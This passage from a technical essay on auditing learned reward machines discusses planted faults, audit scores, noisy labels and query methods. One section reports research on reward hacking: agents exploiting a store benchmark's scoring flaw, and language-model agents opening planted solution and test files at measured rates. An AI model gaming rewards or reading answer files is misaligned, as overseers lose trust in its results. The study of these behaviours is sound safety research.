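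This weakness doesn't seem to affect every task of this kind. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) reports that two standard methods, Q-learning and DDQN, failed to learn a CraftWorld task with wood, iron, a toolshed, a workbench and a factory. The paper's algorithm needed a median of more than 1.2 million training steps. This suggests the task has no easy shortcut, although the standard methods may have failed for other reasons.

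Hyde and Santos mainly aim to learn reward machines without a given labeling function. They look for conflicts, in which the same state, action and next state produce different rewards, and use integer programming to assign machine states that explain them. They start with two machine states and add another whenever the program has no solution. The program also minimizes the number of hidden triggers, the steps that move the machine to a new state. They then train an agent on the resulting machine and add any episode that contradicts it to the data.

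This procedure also searches for exploits. An agent training on the waiting machine would go straight to the treasure and expect a reward at step 9. The environment would give no reward, and the contradiction would force a correction. Rewards that are missing from the machine are harder to find this way, because the agent has little reason to go where the machine predicts no reward. When the task was to deliver both coffee and mail, the learned machines averaged about 3.2 states instead of 4. The agent sometimes settled on fetching the two items in one order and never learned that the other order also worked, though it still performed optimally.

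Hyde and Santos also assume that a machine never returns to a state it has left. Their method represents a loop through two or more states as a chain of new states, so the version of the Key machine that uses up the key would need about two more states for every reward the agent collects. An auditor looking for loops in such a machine's diagram would find only states that lead directly back to themselves.

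Outside these gridworlds, *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online store for testing AI agents, lists design faults in its own scoring that were found by reviewing 756 trials and searching the code. One score was meant to reward agents for keeping the store running, but it divided by the number of time windows the agent had played instead of the number in the task. An agent that quit after 5 of 60 windows could get the maximum score of 1.0. Before the correction, agents got the maximum in 97% of trials, including 16 that they had abandoned. Another flaw made it optimal to refund customers only 80 cents on the dollar.

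Each entry in the catalogue records the exploit, the reward it earned before the correction, the correction, and a test that runs after every code change. An auditor of reward models could likewise save distinguishing traces and run them on every retrained network.

### Planting known exploits

These catalogues contain only the flaws that somebody found. To measure how many a detection method misses, one needs tasks with flaws whose locations are known in advance. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant exploits in text-based games for language models. They wrap each game in a simulated file system, and for every planted exploit h they define

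h(observation, action) = 1 if the action uses the exploit, and 0 otherwise.

Every action passes through the wrapper, so a program can detect each use without a human or a language model as judge. Other automatic detectors are less reliable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses a set of rules to recognize exploits, and 6% of the cases they flagged were false alarms.

The collection has 21 games and four types of exploit. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on five trajectories per game, each with three consecutive rounds. They counted a trajectory as a hack if the model used an exploit at least once.

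| Planted exploit | Games | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | 13 | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| Bug in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| Readable file with the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| Editable file that the opponent sees | 8 | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

The average over all four types was 17.2%. The Wordle bug, for example, makes the game accept a word that is too short and fill in the missing letters correctly. Each model had at most 25 trajectories for the code bugs, so one trajectory changes a model's rate by at least 4 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

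Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 programming tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put the solution and the tests in a folder called admin, with a note describing its contents, and recorded every access. They ran five agents with five levels of warning, for 2,225 runs. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid hacking reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction to avoid solution and test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of tasks without a warning, 59.8% with the general instruction, and 16.3% when told not to read the folder.

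These figures are lower bounds on reward hacking because the monitors detect only the planted exploits. The figures also include cases where an agent opens a file out of curiosity. Results on one type of exploit don't carry over well to another. Of the four models also tested on ImpossibleBench, where passing the tests means violating the specification, GLM-5.2 hacked least often there but most often on the planted files.

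Both projects measure how often agents use an exploit, not how well an auditor finds one. But planted faults could also test an audit of reward machines. In the Key machine, each of the six transitions can lead to either state and give a reward of 0 or 1, so there are 18 ways to get exactly one transition wrong. The table shows what the search finds for each of them in the 100-step episode, assuming the agent reaches the key at step 9 and needs 5 steps between the key and the treasure.

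| Effect of the planted fault | Number of machines | Best learned return | True return of that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpays, and the agent skips the task | 10 | 46 to 100 | 0 |
| Overpays, but the agent still does the task | 2 | 87 or 88 | 87 |
| Never overpays | 6 | 0, 9 or 87 | 0, 9 or 87 |

In one of the ten cases, skipping the task gives only as much reward as doing it. The surplus search finds all 12 machines that give too much reward, including the two that the agent would not exploit. It finds none of the other six, but five of those have a regret of 78 or 87 because they give too little reward. An auditor therefore has to calculate regret as well as search for exploits.

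These results assume that the auditor already has the faulty machine written down. A fuller test would relabel the training trajectories with each of the 18 machines, train a network on each relabelled set and extract a machine from each network. The share of planted faults that the search found would measure how well the whole audit works, since any faults hidden by the extraction would count as misses.

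## Auditing when no true machine is known

The planted faults in the Key machine are useful because the auditor knows what all six transitions should be. In most applications of reward modelling, nobody knows the correct transitions, since people learn a reward from labels when they can't write it down. The auditor then can't calculate several of the scores.

| Score | What the auditor needs | Possible without the true machine? |
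|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism, transition precision and recall | the true machine | no |
| Correctness on traces | the true rewards | no |
| Merged and spurious states | the true machine's states | no |
| Policy regret, surplus search | the true rewards | no |
| Redundant states | the extracted machine | yes |
| Fidelity | the network | yes |
| Stability across training runs | several networks trained on the same data | yes |
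| Accuracy on held-out human labels | labels not used in training | yes |
| Checks of single properties | a written requirement | yes |

Stability means that networks with different random starting weights lead to the same machine. An auditor can measure it by running the Hopcroft-Karp check on each pair of extracted machines, which takes 45 checks for ten networks.

Held-out human labels come closest to replacing the true machine. Let H stand for the human labels, η for the share of trajectories that people label wrongly, and d for the share of trajectories that get different labels from two sources. Then

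|d(M̂, H) − η| ≤ d(M̂, M\*) ≤ d(M̂, H) + η.

If people mislabel 10% of trajectories and the machine disagrees with 5% of their labels, the machine is wrong on between 5% and 15% of trajectories. A machine that agreed with every label would be wrong on the same 10% as the people. Without an estimate of the labeling error rate η, held-out accuracy puts no limit on the machine's errors.

### Passing every available score

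Suppose people watch trajectories from the Key task and report only whether the agent succeeded, meaning it reached the treasure with the key. The machine that uses up the key after one reward is consistent with all their reports, because its return is above zero on exactly the same traces as the true machine's. If ten networks learn this machine and the extraction copies it exactly, then fidelity, stability and held-out accuracy are all 100%. The machine also meets two sensible requirements: no reward before the agent has visited the key zone, and no reward outside the treasure zone. Yet in the earlier 100-step example, an agent that maximizes this machine's reward has a true return of about 9 instead of 85.

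Of the 18 machines with exactly one wrong transition, these two requirements rule out the 12 that give too much reward but none of the 6 that give too little. Adding a third requirement, that every treasure step after the key gives a reward of 1, rules out those 6. But the three requirements together determine the reward on every trace, so an auditor who can write all three has already specified the true machine.

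Parac and colleagues describe a similar failure of Prob-IRM, their method for learning reward machines from unreliable event detectors. In a modified OfficeWorld task, the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine. Prob-IRM, like methods that look for the smallest machine, would learn to reward entering the office without requiring coffee. Every trace from this environment fits that machine, so more data of the same kind can't expose the error. The error starts to matter if the environment changes so that the agent can reach the office another way. One remedy is to generate traces that the machine accepts but the environment can't produce, and add them as negative examples, which requires choosing how long these traces should be.

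Stability across training runs can reveal errors that come from chance, but not errors with a cause that all the runs share. In another of Parac and colleagues' examples, the agent should visit either A or B. Their method prefers the machine with the lowest score, which is 6 points for each transition plus a share of 10 penalty points equal to the share of observed traces the machine rejects. If half the traces end at A and half at B, a machine that accepts both scores 12, while a machine that accepts only A scores 6 + 5 = 11. Two runs could therefore both learn the machine that accepts only A and agree perfectly. As more data arrive, the method can switch back and forth between A and B forever, but the switches become very rare. The tenth machine in the sequence takes 7 new traces and the hundredth about 500 million.

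### The argument for transfer

An auditor who can't check the machine can still check the audit:

1. Choose tasks with known machines, plant errors in their training labels and train networks on them.
2. Audit these networks using only the scores that will be available on the real task.
3. Use the known machines to find β, the share of wrong machines that pass, and α, the share of correct machines that fail.
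4. Audit the real task in the same way.

If a share π of learned machines is wrong before the audit, the share of wrong machines among those that pass is

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)).

With π = 50%, β = 10% and α = 5%, this is about 10%. If β is actually 40% on the real task, this rises to about 30%.

Measuring β takes many planted errors. Even if the 18 faulty Key machines were a random sample of the errors that networks make, an audit that caught all 18 could still miss up to 15% of errors, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample; for example, none of them has extra states, as the waiting machine does. Networks that made their own errors on known tasks would be better test cases.

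The measured rates apply to the real task only if it resembles the test tasks in the number of states, the quality of the event labels and the noise in the human labels. A finite machine must also be able to represent the reward.

### The number of states

Benchmark machines are small, and methods can fail quickly as machines grow. Parac and colleagues varied the number of locations in OfficeWorld's patrol task, using detectors with 80% confidence, the lowest level they tested. Agents did well with up to three locations, began to do worse with four, and did far worse with five. Parac and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of error-free examples. If each required detection is correct independently with a probability of 0.8, all of them are correct in 51% of successful traces for three locations, but only 33% for five. An auditor who had tested the method on at most three locations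 would have had no warning of the decline. Extraction from a network may fail at a different size, so the auditor would have to measure where it fails.

The real task's state count is unknown, but the auditor can raise the extraction's limit on states until the extracted machine stops growing, then choose test tasks with at least as many states. The machine's size also depends on how strongly the method favors small machines. In the coffee-and-mail task, Parac and colleagues found that total penalties of 100 or 200 points, rather than their standard 3,200, led to small machines that did not solve the task reliably.

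### When nobody supplies the event labels

A benchmark's labeling function is correct by design, but in a real task someone has to write it. Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that this takes expert work for each environment and task. If no label marks the place where a reward is due, a reward machine can't represent even a reward that depends only on the agent's position.

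If a detector in the Key task reports n in the key zone, no deterministic machine fits the rewards, just as when labels are too coarse. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes this problem for an agent with a wrong estimate of the labeling function. A program that adds states until some machine fits may never finish. The paper suggests limiting the number of states and falling back on the last machine that fitted the data. This gives the auditor a machine to inspect but no reason to think it is correct.

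Krug and Neider replace labels with conditions on the environment state. The condition for the key zone, for example, would be 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6 and 0.1 ≤ y ≤ 0.3. Their LSRM algorithm starts with a one-state machine and compares its rewards with those from the environment. When they differ, it searches for a new machine that fits all the trajectories that contradicted earlier ones. LSRM needs a reward at every step, which a reward network provides but human labels of whole trajectories don't. An auditor could therefore round the network's rewards and use them to learn a machine whose conditions a person can read, though this use of LSRM is untested.

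In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab and colleagues infer a reward machine without using rewards or labels. They assume an observer knows the agent's action probabilities after every route up to a certain length. As in their earlier method, a logic solver uses pairs of routes after which the agent acts differently, but it must now find a labeling of the cells as well as a machine.

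A test of this method used a 4-by-4 grid with routes of up to 9 cells. The solver found 12 solutions for a warehouse task with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, and 36 for a patrol of four rooms. Within each task, the solutions differed only in the names of states and labels, so the method had recovered both the machine and the layout.

The patrol produced about 414 million pairs of routes, taking up 25 GB. An active version of the method queries only selected pairs, preferably those whose two routes end in the same state in half of the remaining candidate machines and in different states in the other half. If the agent's behavior shows that the states must differ, the pair rules out about half the candidates. The search started with 1,152 candidates and queried 250 pairs at each route length. By length 13, it had found the right solution in 29 of 30 trials in its better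 setting, while randomly chosen pairs left 378 candidates on average.

An auditor using this method has to choose which agent to observe. If the agent was trained on the learned reward, the solver would find a machine for that reward, including its errors. Recovering the true machine requires an agent, probably a person, who already does the task optimally, and enough demonstrations to estimate that agent's action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues describe their framework as a foundational step and leave limited data and continuous environments to later work.

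### Machines learned from noisy detectors

A detector that is usually right can still be unreliable when it reports a rare event. In an example from Parac and colleagues, 2 of 108 cells have a coffee machine and the detector is right 99% of the time in every cell. When it signals coffee, there is only a 65% chance that the agent is at a coffee machine, because false alarms from the other 106 cells are about half as common as correct signals.

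Prob-IRM keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it at every step. To learn the machine, it samples ten definite traces from each uncertain one, then uses a logic program to find the machine that best balances simplicity and fit. A single noisy trace can't refute a machine with certainty, so Prob-IRM starts a new search only when the average error over many episodes passes a threshold.

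Parac and colleagues compared agents using these learned machines with agents given handcrafted ones.

| Test | Result with the learned machine |
|---|---|
| Three OfficeWorld tasks, noise in the first event needed | similar return but slower learning; worse on the four-location patrol at 80% confidence |
| Three tasks of touching moving colored balls in order, same noise | solved at every noise level |
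| Coffee task, noise in all detectors | higher return than with the handcrafted machine |
| Coffee task, detectors trained on 1,000 random episodes | slightly lower return; both fell short of the best possible |

The result with noise in all detectors shows that an agent's success can be a misleading measure of its machine. With the handcrafted machine, there is a small risk at every step that false signals for coffee and office will make the task look finished. The agent ends the episode when the probability that it has finished or failed reaches 50%, so a risk of 0.7% per step is enough to end it after 100 steps. With the learned machine, this probability rises more slowly, which makes the task easier to learn. An auditor who compared only the agents' returns would choose the learned machine over the correct one.

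The comparison covers returns but not the machines' structure. Parac and colleagues released the learned machines, so anyone could check whether these are equivalent to the handcrafted ones.

Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent knows for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Early and colleagues tested the opposite case, with exact positions and unreliable labels for whole trajectories. A real task may have both problems, and neither set of experiments shows how they combine.

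### Simulated and human labels

Human labels differ from Early and colleagues' simulated returns because people prefer comparisons to numbers, label only part of the data and are sometimes unsure, which makes their labels noisy. Using comparisons affects how much a network can learn from each label, since a return between 0 and 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits of information and a choice between two trajectories at most 1. It would also require a different loss function.

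Early and colleagues tested only noise, which they added by swapping return labels between trajectories. This keeps the overall distribution of labels the same. They trained three networks per setting and left out Lunar Lander because it took too long. As noise increased, the errors grew at different rates in different tasks, usually more smoothly for returns than for single rewards. The skip-connection design stayed the most accurate in most cases. It was robust to noise except in its reward error on Timer, where the mixture of positive and negative rewards made the effect of noise especially hard to predict. Early and colleagues say the results give them some confidence that the method will work with human labels.

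However, swapping is a mild kind of noise. If a share p of trajectories receives labels from random others, the average label for a trajectory with true return G is

(1 − p)G + pḠ,

where Ḡ is the average return in the data. With p = 0.3 and Ḡ = 20, a network that fits these averages perfectly predicts 6 for a true return of 0 and 65.5 for a true return of 85. In the Key task, it can do so by giving 0.76 for a treasure step with the key and 0.06 for any other step. Rounding turns these rewards back into 1 and 0, and the best policy stays the same even without rounding.

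Human errors may be less evenly spread. Suppose people assume that an agent that stays in the treasure zone for a long time must have the key. If the agent waits there without the key in 10% of the trajectories, fewer labels are wrong than in the example above, but all the labels for this behavior are wrong. The machine that best fits the labels then rewards waiting, and it also fits held-out labels from the same people. An auditor could test for this by planting the same error in simulated labels. Better still, people could label trajectories from the Key task itself, which would give a direct estimate of η and show where their errors cluster.

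Early and colleagues also ask whether a planning agent should aim for a spectacular final day or a holiday that is good throughout, if a traveller's rating gives extra weight to the best and last moments. They leave the answer to others, but argue that the reward model has to include this bias in either case. More accurate labels can't settle the question, so until someone decides, there are two candidates for the true machine.

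### Rewards that need too many states

The traveller's way of rating also determines how large the machine has to be. Suppose each day gets a score from 1 to 5, and each day's reward is the change it makes to the overall rating. If the rating is the average of the best and last scores, the machine needs 16 states, one for the start and one for each possible combination of best and last score. If the rating is the average of all the days in a two-week trip, the machine needs 378 states to keep track of the number of days and the total score, not counting a final state. If the trip can be any length, no finite machine can keep track of that average.

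An LSTM may learn such a reward anyway. In one of Early and colleagues' preliminary tests, each step moves a dial up or down by some amount and supplies a value, and the reward is the dial's new position times that value. The position can be any real number, so a finite machine can only approximate the reward. The skip-connection network had a mean squared reward error of 0.022, compared with 0.954 for a network without memory.

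Clustering would still produce a finite machine from this network, and the machine might look accurate on short traces with coarse rounding. The auditor should therefore repeat the extraction with longer traces and finer rounding. If the machine keeps growing, either the reward is not finite-state or the network has a fault such as the drift in the Key model, but the growth alone doesn't show which.

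### Asking people about chosen traces

When networks trained on the same labels lead to different machines, the auditor can find a trace that separates them and ask a person to judge it. One trace is enough to separate four versions of the Key machine.

| Machine | Rewards on t t t t k t t | Return |
|---|---|---|
| True machine | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the key | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 6 |
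| Uses up the key | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Waiting machine | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 |

The steps the agent takes to travel between the zones don't change these rewards, so a person who gives the correct return identifies the true machine with one answer. Comparisons give less information. If the person prefers one treasure step with the key to four without it, this rules out the machine that ignores the key, which gives the four steps a higher return, and the waiting machine, which gives both trajectories the same return. It doesn't rule out the machine that uses up the key.

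People also make mistakes. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is wrong about 6% of the time. Asking one person five times may not help, because the same misunderstanding can affect every answer. Parac and colleagues report this problem with their coffee detector. When the agent stays in one cell and receives the same signal three times, its estimate of the probability that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although the repeated signals add no new information.

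If all the networks share an error, no trace separates them, and the auditor has to choose questions in another way. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed showing people the behavior that the reward model rates most highly. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment from random trajectories. It then constructs a trajectory τ that maximizes

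J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the environment model and a larger λ makes the result more realistic. J takes four forms:

| What J maximizes | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Predicted reward | find bad behavior that the model rates highly |
| The negative of predicted reward | collect more examples of unsafe states |
| Disagreement among several reward models | get labels that are likely to change the model |
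| Distance from trajectories already labeled | add variety to the data |

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models train on those labels. Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In a navigation task, it learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Agents trained with the baseline methods failed 75% of the time.

For the waiting machine, the query with the highest predicted reward would be the shortcut, which anyone who knows the task would reject. But if the rewards for waiting started only at the 20th treasure step, that query would show the proper route and would not reveal the fault. A query for unfamiliar behavior would be more likely to reveal it if long waits were missing from the training data. A query chosen because the reward models disagree would help only if some of them did not share the fault.

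ReQueST scores each step separately, so its reward model can't represent the Key task. Early and colleagues added memory in 2022, but trained on simulated labels for trajectories they had already collected. In 2026, Shehab and colleagues published an active method that chooses queries for learning reward machines, but the answers come from an agent's policy. None of the three combines memory, chosen queries and answers from real people.

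### Showing people the machine

An auditor can also show people the extracted machine and ask whether it is right. Krug and Neider write that a learned machine gives the user insight into the structure of the task. A limited search found no study that measured how often people notice errors in a displayed automaton, although it did find some similar research.

In *STL* (2023), 62 adults judged whether a specification in temporal logic would always produce winning plans in a game of capture the flag. They earned a bonus for correct answers. The experiment tested whether people were more accurate and confident when they had more education or experience with formal methods, and when the specifications were simpler or were not shown as raw formulas. The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols. A table for the Key machine has 6 transitions, while one for the Charger task has 153.

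In *FSM Error Messages* (2019), students debugged programs for automata and grammars, with or without informative error messages. On three of the programs, students who saw the messages left 20%, 9% and 29% fewer errors on average. But on the program with the 29% difference, all the students without messages and most of those with them fixed neither of the two bugs. This suggests that people can miss errors even when they know some exist, though the students worked on code, so the result may not apply to diagrams.

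Running a machine step by step may help more than reading it. *Visual Designing and Debugging of Deterministic Finite-State Machines in FSM* (2020) describes a student's three-state machine for strings that start and end with *a*. The student wrote down what each state meant, and all the tests of these descriptions passed. But in a visualization tool, a string that began with *a* left the machine in the state for strings that don't begin with *a*. The student had probably left out a transition, since the software sends missing transitions to that state. This single worked example can't show how often people would find such an error.

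A direct experiment would take little work. Researchers could explain the Key task to participants, show them the 18 faulty machines mixed with correct ones, and ask which were wrong. Half of the participants could see only the transition table, while the others could also run traces through the machine. Each group's miss rate would be the share of faulty machines it accepted, the same quantity that the transfer argument requires for the rest of the audit.
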